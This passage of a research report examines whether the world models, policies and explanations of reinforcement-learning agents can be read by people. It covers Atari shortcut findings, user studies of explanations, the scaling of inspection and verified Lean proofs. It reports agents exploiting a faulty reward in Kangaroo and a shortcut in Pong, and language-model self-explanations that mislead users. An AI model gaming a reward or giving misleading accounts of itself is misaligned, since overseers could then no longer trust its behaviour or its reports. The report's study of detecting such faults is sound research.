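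Another game, Kangaroo, had a fault in its reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to stay and punch, and got fairly high scores without completing the level. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, the SCoBots completed the level. Someone with an accurate forecast of what punching and climbing lead to could not have found this problem without also knowing how the game awards points.

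### What a world model of Pong would add

SCoBots have an explicit layer of objects but do not predict what the objects will do next, so they have no world model in this report's sense. Delfosse and colleagues read the policy, so their result is evidence that a readable policy can expose a bad reason for acting. It does not show whether a readable world model would have exposed it too.

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, extracted such a model from Pong. Their tool, COMET, is unrelated to the agent of the same name described above. It searches for short equations that describe how the numbers in the game's memory change and how they determine what is on the screen. A language model then names the variables. From one game of about 8,000 steps, COMET correctly identified the numbers for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed,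 and the researchers confirmed such variables by changing them and watching the screen.

But the extracted model also contained a version of the same shortcut. In the model, the enemy's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, whereas in the game it moves towards the ball. If the ball is below the paddle and rising, the model's rule sends the paddle up, while the real one sends it down. Such moments are rare, and the tool is designed to favor simple equations, so it produced the wrong rule. Dillies and colleagues could spot the mistake because they knew how the game works. They suggest that the tool could catch it by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the enemy's movement changes as the rule predicts.

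Even a corrected model would not show what an agent had learned. A careful reader could see from it that the enemy follows the ball, and so that the shortcut exists, but not whether the policy uses it. Training the policy inside the model would not prevent the shortcut either, because an accurate model of Pong would reproduce the real game's correlation between the enemy and the ball.

A structured model could still help engineers repair the policy. They could change the one rule that governs the enemy and train the policy in imagined games where the enemy stands still or moves at random. Following the enemy's paddle would then lose points. A latent model like Dreamer's may have no separate enemy rule that engineers could change.

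### Easier games and lower scores

Pong might not be typical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests for similar weaknesses using HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 modified Atari games. Many of the changes make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one modified version stops all the cars.

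The researchers trained agents on the original games and tested them on about 30 modifications of 17 games. Every type of agent did worse overall on the modified versions. To check that these were not simply harder, the researchers had about 130 people practise one of 15 original games and then play both it and a modified version. People scored higher on the modified version in 13 games and lower in two. The drop was slight in one and noticeable in the other, a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze.

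Agents that receive a list of objects coped well with changes of colour, as expected if colour plays little part in their decisions. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works caused large drops for all the object-based agents. Naming the objects removes shortcuts that depend on how things look, but not those that depend on how objects usually move together, such as relying on the enemy's paddle in Pong.

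A lower score on an easier game shows that the policy relied on something the change removed or altered, but not what that was. In Freeway, an agent might time its steps by the movement of a particular car, or stopped cars might be so unfamiliar that its network responds unpredictably. In Pong, the decision tree showed which variable the policy relied on, and making the enemy invisible confirmed it. These agents are small networks that each learned a single game, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about larger and more general systems.

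### Attention maps as explanations

The importance maps in Pong correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the deep networks, but not how the networks used it. A player might look at the opponent's paddle to aim the ball away from it, which is good tactics, or to guess where the ball is. Either use would make the paddle important on the map, and people who saw the map assumed the reason was tactical.

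The attention weights in STICA and COMET have a better claim to be explanations because they are part of the calculation that produces the action. Both agents use the same mechanism. A small network gives each object $k$ a causality score $p_k$ between 0 and 1, and the policy network multiplies its ordinary attention $a_k$ to the object by that score. The final weight in a layer is

$$\tilde{a}_k = \frac{p_k\,a_k}{a_0 + \sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

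where $a_0$ is the attention that the slot for the action pays to itself, and the sum covers all the objects. Suppose that in Pong $a_0$ is 0.2 and the ordinary attention is 0.4 each for the ball and the enemy. If both have a score of 0.9, each ends up with 39% of the weight. If the enemy's score falls to 0.1, its weight falls to 7% and the ball's rises to 60%. A low score therefore really does limit what the layer takes from an object.

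Like the importance maps, a high score does not show how the agent uses the object. The enemy could score 39% both for an agent that copies its height and for an agent that aims away from it. In COMET, another network also updates each object's representation using all the others before the policy and value networks receive them. The slot that covers the enemy may therefore contain information about the ball, the same kind of leakage that makes concept labels unreliable in image classifiers.

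The scores can also be wrong about what is relevant. Vakhitov and colleagues show examples from all their tasks, and in most of them the target or the agent itself gets the highest score. But in a shooting game, COMET gave a high score to a piece of background, and in one of the comparison tasks its value network assigned the wrong relevance scores to both the agent and the target. A user who saw these scores could at least tell that something was wrong, which was not possible from the maps in Pong because they highlighted the objects a person would have chosen.

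A better test is to change an object and see whether the agent's action changes. If an agent moves its paddle differently when only the enemy has moved, it is using the enemy's position, and the direction of the change suggests how. This test is easier with structured agents because an experimenter can alter one object's entry and leave the rest alone. But the experimenter still has to decide which objects to alter and in which situations. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues hid the enemy after the decision tree had suggested that the agent was relying on it.

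## What people can predict from an agent's model, values or plans

Anyone who had read the Pong agent's decision tree could have predicted that the agent would play badly once the enemy's paddle disappeared. Researchers can test whether a decision is legible by measuring whether people make such predictions correctly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the usual measure forward simulation accuracy, which is the share of new cases in which a person uses an explanation to predict the AI's decision correctly. The researchers hide the decision itself so that people can't simply read off the answer.

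Prediction accuracy measures only part of what makes a decision legible. The worker who has watched the warehouse robot take the short route for a year would predict its route perfectly on an ordinary morning without knowing any of its reasons. A good test therefore uses unfamiliar situations and a comparison group that gets no explanation. The number of options also affects how often a guess is right. In one question in *CausalXRL* (2026), people see a position in a strategy game and choose which of eight plans they think the agent will follow, so a random guess is right one time in eight.

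Some questions are too hard or too easy to show whether an explanation helped. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people predict an agent's moves in a game of four-in-a-row on a 36-square board. On two of the four moves, only three people chose the right square. On another, a winning move, about nine in ten did. Many of the wrong answers were nearly right, since 62% of people expected one particular square that the agent ranked highly. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore propose partial credit, based on how the agent ranks the predicted move.

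### Satisfaction with an explanation

It is easier to ask people whether they like an explanation or feel they understand it than to test whether they can use it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings show people's opinions, not whether the explanation helps them do anything.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people tried to work out an agent's goal from four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

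| What people saw | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A map of what on the screen most affected the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the agent almost as well from its next action as from the video, but they identified its goal about half as often from the next action. When they saw the next action and felt very confident about the goal, they were right only 21% of the time. The expected rewards got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. People who saw them beat chance mostly on the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better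 than chance.

### What the agent attends to and the reward it expects

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two types of explanation separately and together. Their 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

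One group saw importance maps, like those for the deep networks in Pong. Another saw reward bars, which split the expected reward for each action into types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to allied towns. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw only the game. The bars rely on a value function with a separate part for each type of reward $c$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the warehouse robot with $w$ = 1,000, the short route would have a bar of −20 for time and a bar of −20 for collisions. Someone who also knew from the world model that the chance of a collision is 2% could divide 20 by 0.02 to recover $w$. They could then predict that the robot would switch to the long route if the chance rose to 5%. They would need both the bars and the world model to make this prediction.

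At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent decided, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

People who had seen both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who had seen neither. The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's value estimates, which included large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. This happened because the agent had sometimes hit allies at random during training. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

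Prediction depended much more on the situation. On one decision, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, giving reasons such as its low health or the threat it posed to an ally. About two thirds of those who predicted the target correctly had seen the bars. On three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with no explanation could easily guess this, but some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the study, reports that the combined explanation took disproportionate mental effort.

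When Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed the predictions with partial credit, they found no significant overall difference between the four groups, so people who could describe the agent better did not clearly predict its decisions better. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, and gains on some decisions may have cancelled out losses on others.

### Explanations from a causal model

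*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) is the study closest to the question of a legible world model. Its agent chose among four actions in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and had no world model of its own. The researchers drew a causal graph of nine variables, such as the numbers of barracks and army units, and labelled its arrows with the agent's actions. A program then learned the strength of each link from the agent's experience.

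The graph ended in the variables that earned reward, which were the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. If a participant asked why the agent had not built barracks, the answer was that a supply depot was more desirable because the agent needed more depots to destroy units and buildings.

The 120 participants watched clips and asked such questions, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. People given the causal explanations averaged 10.90, significantly more than people who had seen only the video (8.53) or people who had been told which variables each action was likely to increase (8.97). People given a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly more than either of those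 two groups.

Here too, ratings and predictions did not change together. The causal explanations improved people's predictions but did not significantly raise their ratings of their own understanding or their trust in the agent.

Besides a world model, these explanations included the agent's goal and implied that the agent chose whatever served that goal best. The study therefore cannot show how well people would have predicted the agent from the causal links alone.

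The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added information about the policy. Its fuller explanations used a decision tree that imitated the agent's choices, and they included a later action that the current one would make possible. For example, the agent trains marines because it has fewer than 18 units and needs more before it can attack. Ninety people each answered four questions about each of three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each scenario.

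| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Causal explanation with policy tree and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The fuller explanations beat no explanation in every scenario. The causal explanations did so only in the fight against the enemy base, and only on one of the two statistical tests. The fuller version was significantly better than the causal one only in the building task, where participants had to say what they should do next, not what the agent would do. In the scenarios that tested predictions of the agent, the fuller version scored 7 and 9 percentage points higher than the causal one, which could be due to chance. The causal explanations may well account for much of the gain there, though they still included the goal. The researchers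 also added the tree and the later action together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The evidence about the policy is clearer from a test on programs, which compared predictions from the causal equations with predictions from the decision tree in six environments. The tree was more accurate in all six. In Cart Pole, its accuracy was 97%, compared with 86% for the equations, and for a simulated walking robot it was 68%, compared with 57%. To predict anything from the equations, the program had to assume that the agent would take whichever action had the largest effect on its variable.

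### What the agent expected to find

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used a world model to explain failures. An ordinary world model can show what would have happened if the agent had taken the action the user wanted, but they argue that this does not explain why the agent did something else. They therefore trained a reverse world model, which takes an action and its result and generates the state that would have come before. The user sees a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the desired action.

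The researchers tested this on DreamerV3 agents that made coffee from ingredients such as lava in a small, Minecraft-like world. The agents had trained in a world that never changed, and they failed when the researchers moved, blocked or removed one object. All 70 participants watched a video and saw four snapshots of each failure, and 37 of them also saw the reverse model's picture beside each snapshot. To identify the cause, every participant then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it.

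People with the pictures found the cause 65% of the time, and people without them 27%. The gain was large when the researchers had moved an object the agent needed (86% against 33%). When they had removed an object it did not need, only 27% of people with the pictures found the cause, against 3% without them. The task was to diagnose a failure, not to predict an action, and a picture of the expected world next to the real one could reduce it largely to spotting differences. People with the pictures also reported more satisfaction, less mental effort and more trust, even though they had just watched the agent fail four times.

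The pictures depend on the agent's behaviour as well as on how the world works. By Bayes' rule, the probability that state $s$ came before action $a$ and result $s'$ is

$$P(s \mid s', a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,d(s)$$

where $p$ is the ordinary world model, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the agent took the action in that state, and $d(s)$ is how often it was in that state. Suppose the warehouse robot has only ever taken the short route when the floor was empty. The reverse model's picture for the short route will then show an empty floor. This reflects the robot's past choices, since nothing in the building prevents it from taking the route when the worker is there.

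### Programs that predict from plans

People may fail to predict an agent because the explanation lacks the necessary information or because they misread it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided misreading by training neural networks to make the predictions. The agents played Sokoban, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched all of the agent's next five actions.

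The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time when it received only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. If errors were independent, accuracy on a single action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Even MuZero's own plan doesn't predict its actions perfectly, because it searches again after every move and can change its plan.

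The predictor gained much less from the neuron activations of two agents with no explicit plan. One of them was a recurrent network of the kind in which Bush and colleagues later found plans, so its activations may have contained a plan that the predictor could not extract.

For these two agents, Chung and colleagues also ran the policy inside a separately trained world model and watched what it did. This worked even better than reading MuZero's plans, because the world model was almost perfect. They then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the model, making some of the agent's actions fail at random, or obscuring the player's position. Action predictions from simulation generally got worse by more than those from plans. An agent may follow a plan even if it rests on poor forecasts, but a policy in a badly simulated world faces situations it has never encountered and may behave quite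 differently there.

Another test was to predict whether the player would step on a blue square within five moves. The square had no effect on the reward, and the activations did not improve these predictions. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents may have ignored the square. The same could happen with a harm that the designers forgot to include in the reward. Simulation in an accurate world model predicted very well whether the player would step on the square, but it also needed the agent's policy.

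### Explanations in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations in a real self-driving car, on a closed course or private lot with a safety driver. The car's planner generates possible paths, gives each a learned reward for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the best. Their method, CW-Net, makes the planner calculate this reward from named concepts such as "close to cyclist", so it explains how the planner scores paths rather than how it predicts the world. In simulation, adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1%. On average, only 23% of its concept detections were correct.

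Even a false detection could explain the car's behaviour. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. In another case, the driver thought the car had stopped because of a passenger pick-up area, while the display indicated the parked cars nearby. After the driver moved the car away from them, it set off.

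In the most revealing case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1%, so the driver became more cautious and started the tests at lower speeds. The team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car. Someone who checked only the list of detected objects could easily have concluded that the planner was avoiding the cyclist.

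In an online study, 120 people followed reconstructions of the three situations and rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 when the explanations came from CW-Net and 5.46 when they were generic. The CW-Net explanations therefore helped people reject a particular wrong belief, which is easier than predicting what the car will do in a new situation.

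### Which part of the agent helped

Most of these explanations combined information about several parts of the agent.

| Study | Forecasts | Values | Plan or policy | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | no | reward bars | no | descriptions of the agent |
| Madumal and colleagues | causal graph | goal | no | predictions of the next action |
| Singh and colleagues | expected state | no | indirectly | diagnosis of failures |
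| Chung and colleagues, plans | predicted states | predicted rewards | search plan | predictions of five actions |
| Kenny and colleagues | no | concepts behind the reward | no | rejection of wrong beliefs |

None of these studies gave people an agent's forecasts while hiding everything about its values and choices. Participants also watched the agents act, so they could infer some of the agents' values. A more direct test could use the warehouse robot. One group would see the times and risks of both routes, a second group would also see $w$, and both groups would predict the robot's choice as the risks changed.

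Studies of explanations based on an agent's policy show that the form of an explanation matters, as well as which part of the agent it describes. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), plain-language explanations helped people predict an agent's next action far more accurately, about as much as explanations by human experts did. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) showed people examples of an agent's behaviour in varied situations, but they identified its behaviour correctly 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. *RACCER* (2023) compared two ways of showing how a situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently. People correctly predicted the agent's actions 76% of the time with one and 71% with the other.

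The studies' percentages are not comparable because the tasks and the odds of guessing correctly differ. The worlds were also small. Madumal and colleagues needed only nine variables, and the coffee-making agents lived on a 15-by-15 grid. Most participants spent less than an hour with an agent, which is too short to show what an experienced operator could learn.

Agents based on language models can explain themselves in words, but their explanations can also mislead people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted how a model would answer a changed version of a question, before and after reading its explanation of the original answer. They could often apply the criterion stated in the explanation when the change concerned something it mentioned. Otherwise they had no rule to apply, and a persuasive explanation sometimes led them to replace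 a correct prediction with a wrong one.

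## Inspecting a world model with thousands of entities

The causal graph of the StarCraft agent had nine variables, and the warehouse robot's world model lists one box, one worker and two routes. A model of a real warehouse might have 3,000 entities, including boxes, shelves, doors, vehicles and people. Each entry could be as readable as in the small model, but inspecting the model would mean checking each part, checking each interaction and predicting what the whole will do, and these three tasks grow at very different rates.

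### Parts, interactions and the whole

To check an entry in the model, someone has to find out whether it tracks what its name suggests, for example whether "door 14" is open in the model when the real door is open. This work grows in proportion to the number of entities. At ten minutes each, 3,000 entities take 500 hours, which a small team could manage in a few weeks.

Interactions grow faster because any two entities might affect each other. The number of possible pairs is

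$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 2{,}999}{2} = 4{,}498{,}500$$

A causal graph shortens the inspection by listing the links that the model contains. If each of 3,000 entities directly affects four others, there are only 12,000 links to inspect.

| What someone checks | Number | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| Links, at four per entity | 12,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
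| All pairs | 4,498,500 | 156 eight-hour days |
| All groups of three | about 4.5 billion | about 428 years of eight-hour days |

One second is hardly enough to read two names, so the real times would be much longer. The list of 12,000 links also omits any link the model should have but lacks. If nobody drew an arrow from "wet floor" to "braking distance", a reader who checks the existing arrows will not find the mistake. To find it, someone has to consider the millions of pairs the model treats as unrelated.

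Grouping entities into types makes inspection easier. If the 3,000 entities belong to 30 types and the same rules apply to every member of a type, there are only 465 pairs of types to consider, counting each type paired with itself. Exceptions, such as the one door that sticks, still need separate checks. The checks also have to be very reliable. If each of the 12,000 links independently has a 99.9% chance of being right after inspection, about 12 will still be wrong on average, and the chance that all are right is about six in a million.

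Predicting what the whole model will do is much harder. Even if each entity had only two possible states, the model would have about $10^{903}$, compared with about $10^{172}$ positions in Go. Sparse links leave fewer things to check, but effects still spread. An entity that affects four others can affect 16 at the second step and, if the paths do not overlap, more than 3,000 by the sixth. Effects spread more slowly if the links are local as well as sparse. On a grid where each entity affects only its four neighbours, a change reaches at most 85 entities in six steps, including the one where it started.

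Suppose a door in the warehouse jams for ten seconds. A robot waits in front of it and blocks an aisle, so a second robot takes a detour. A worker expecting a box from the second robot walks onto the short route to look for it, just as a third robot comes along. Each link is correct and easy to understand, but an inspector who approved them one at a time would probably not notice that a jammed door can put a worker in a robot's path.

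Even when local rules are clear, there may be no faster way to find the outcome than to run them. Conway's Game of Life is an unlimited grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. These rules are easy to learn, but patterns in Life can imitate any computer, so no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. An agent's world model adds a further complication, because what happens next also depends on what the agent does, and the model does not contain the agent's choices.

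### How many variables people can relate at once

Some interactions make sense only if a person considers several variables together. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can consider at once in *How many variables can humans process?* They gave 30 academics bar charts and incomplete descriptions of what the charts showed. A simple description might say that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each added variable, such as icing, changes how the others interact.

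Participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". In the same piece, Halford warns that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task. An inspector who did this could approve a model after checking only a simplified version of it.

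If each entity in the warehouse model affects four others, it also has four causes on average. Where those causes interact, understanding even one entity reaches the limit that the study found. But the researchers chose problems that people could not easily split into steps. An inspector with paper, a computer and several days can split many problems, so the limit matters most for interactions that cannot be split this way.

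Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how larger sets of rules affect people's speed and accuracy. They recruited 900 people online and analysed answers from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants read the rules of an imaginary system that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so they couldn't rely on earlier knowledge. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither clearly reduced accuracy, but no set of rules had more than ten lines or five new concepts.

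People were also generally slower and less accurate at saying whether changing one input would change the result than at working out the system's recommendation. Questions about such changes are the ones a legible world model is supposed to help people answer.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people on whether they notice a model's mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in every version.

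People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the formula when it was badly wrong, as it was for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Those who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the formula's output and at estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Too much information seems to have been the cause. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better in an experiment where they estimated the price before seeing the model. Inspectors of a world model might therefore do better if they wrote down what they expected before reading an entry. They would still need something to draw their attention to the odd cases, and they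 would be inspecting a graph of 12,000 links rather than a formula with eight weights.

### Readable equations and untraceable errors

Scientists have long used simulations that nobody can follow from start to finish. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. He calls it essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible ever to know them all.

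A model can be opaque in this way even when anyone in the field can read its equations. A weather simulation performs an enormous number of simple calculations. A meteorologist can look up any one of them but can't go through enough to see why a simulated storm turned north. The warehouse model would have the same problem after a few thousand steps, even if all its entries had clear and accurate names.

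It can also be hard to find out which part of a simulation is wrong. A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, ice and so on, which combine well-understood physics with approximations of processes too small to calculate, such as cloud formation. The modules exchange results throughout a run, and modellers adjust the approximations until the whole model behaves well. In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that when such a model disagrees with observations, scientists often cannot tell which module is responsible.

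Errors in a world model can cancel out, so correcting one entry can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose the short route in the warehouse is 20 metres long and the robot drives at 1 metre per second, but the world model has 24 metres and 1.2 metres per second. Its forecast of 20 seconds is still correct. If an engineer measures the robot's speed and corrects only that entry, the forecast becomes 24 seconds. With two entries, the engineer will soon find the other error. If a program has fitted thousands of links to the same records, many errors could cancel out in this way, and some may do so in groups of more than two.

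People still have good reasons to trust some simulations. Forecasters know how reliable their weather forecasts are because they have compared many of them with the weather that followed. Reading the equations cannot replace that track record. A track record is less useful for an agent that behaves in new ways, because its actions may create conditions the record does not cover. But engineers can experiment on the warehouse, unlike the climate. They can jam a door and compare what happens with the forecast for that one change.

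### Learning a large model in pieces

People understand some things that involve far more than four variables, such as the human body or a large computer program. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025), a plan for producing a readable world model of very wide scope, attributes this to chunking. A person breaks a complex thing into parts, understands each part, and understands the whole in terms of the parts. Biologists, for example, think in terms of cells, tissues and organs.

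Chunking also works from the top down. To predict how an event abroad will affect an acquaintance's job, a person can think about its effect on the economy, then on the acquaintance's company, then on the job, and ignore every other company. Each step is small enough for working memory. If the warehouse model had three main areas, with ten zones in each area and ten groups of ten entities in each zone, a reader could reach any of the 3,000 entities in four choices.

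Ruthenis expects that a reader could start anywhere in a well-organised model, trace an entry's definition back to familiar terms, and then work forwards again. Ruthenis compares the effort to learning "a vast complex codebase" together with new physics from a textbook. Ruthenis argues that a human mind can already read its own world model, in answer to the objection that advanced world models are bound to be messy. But each person built their own model over a lifetime, and reading another person's or a machine's may be much harder. Ruthenis also concedes that parts of a person's model may be accessible only to intuition.

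Psychological research supports the idea of chunking but also shows that a chunk hides the relations inside it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, use the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can treat it as one number on a dial. Physicists use speed to define acceleration and acceleration to define force, without having to relate more than four quantities at once. But the number on the dial does not show how speed depends on distance and time, and anyone who needs to know that has to unpack the chunk. In the same way, a reader who treats "loading bay" as a single unit cannot see that one of the boxes inside it is blocking a fire door.

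Some relations cannot be split into smaller ones without losing information. In an example from Halford, Wilson and Phillips, John played tennis at the school, and John and Mark both played soccer at the park. A reader can store these facts as two lists, one of who played what and one of where each game took place, and recover them by combining the lists. Now suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. Combining the lists would then wrongly suggest that John may have played soccer there too. To get the facts right, a reader has to keep person, game and place together.

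How well chunking works therefore depends on how the world is structured. Ruthenis argues that the structure suits chunking, because the details of one part are mostly independent of those of another once the high-level state is known. This is plausible for much of everyday life. Accidents may be an exception, since a summary of warehouse traffic would probably leave out a door that jams for ten seconds, even if the jam causes one.

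Naming the chunks is not enough by itself either. Lage and colleagues found that people answered about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when the condition had its own name and definition, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The participants had only just met these concepts, though, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips stress that chunking is a form of learning that takes time. An engineer who had worked with the warehouse model for a year might well benefit from names that slow down a newcomer.

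The discussion of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* considers even larger models. One reviewer thought a causal model with five parameters was obviously easier to read than a network with five thousand. But if the models had a trillion and a quadrillion unlabelled parameters, the reviewer wrote, basically neither would be interpretable, even if the smaller one were still easier in some technical sense. Another participant pointed out that nobody has time to label a billion nodes, and anyone who did would still have to check that the labels were true.

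An opponent of this view listed large symbolic models that are useful and far more readable than neural networks, although no one person may understand any of them completely. The examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. But people designed these models, so their parts had purposes and names from the start. The opponent agreed that the difficult part is getting a program to produce models like these.

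Knowing a world model's structure may help even if its contents are unreadable. One participant imagined researchers discovering that a neural network was running a known algorithm on a huge graph of probabilities. They would have learned a lot about how the network reaches its answers, even without knowing what the nodes stand for. If a system were built on such a graph, they would know this from the start. This knowledge is useful, but it concerns how the system calculates more than what the model represents about the world.

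The warehouse model, with 3,000 named entities, is much closer to the game engine than to a trillion-parameter model, and a team could probably become familiar with it. An agent that has to handle anything people do would need a far larger model, and most of its parts would have to be learned.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians have found a way to rely on texts that are too long to read. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second would need 590 eight-hour days to finish it. One independent checker checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

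A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

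The communities also wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in the proof. So they could be sure the theorem was true before people fully understood why. In the terms used earlier for world models, the proof was machine-analysable but not yet legible.

People do have to read the theorem statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements of the release's five main theorems, which take up about twenty lines. The statements use definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which has more than 100,000 definitions by over 700 contributors, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Mathlib is a good example of chunking, because a mathematician can use a theorem from the library without rereading its proof.

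Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A similar problem arose with the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns an arbitrary one there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that their first formal statement of the hypothesis overlooked this point, which two other mathematicians noticed. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false.

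Some statements are much longer. The recent Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

A program could prove in the same way, for example, that a robot on the long route cannot touch a worker in any of the warehouse model's $10^{903}$ states. Nobody would have to foresee what the whole model will do, because the proof would cover everything the model can do. But the proof would establish only the property someone had chosen to check, and it may be hard to find, since problems of this kind can be as difficult as the hardest planning problems. Proofs are becoming easier to find, though. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of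 Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

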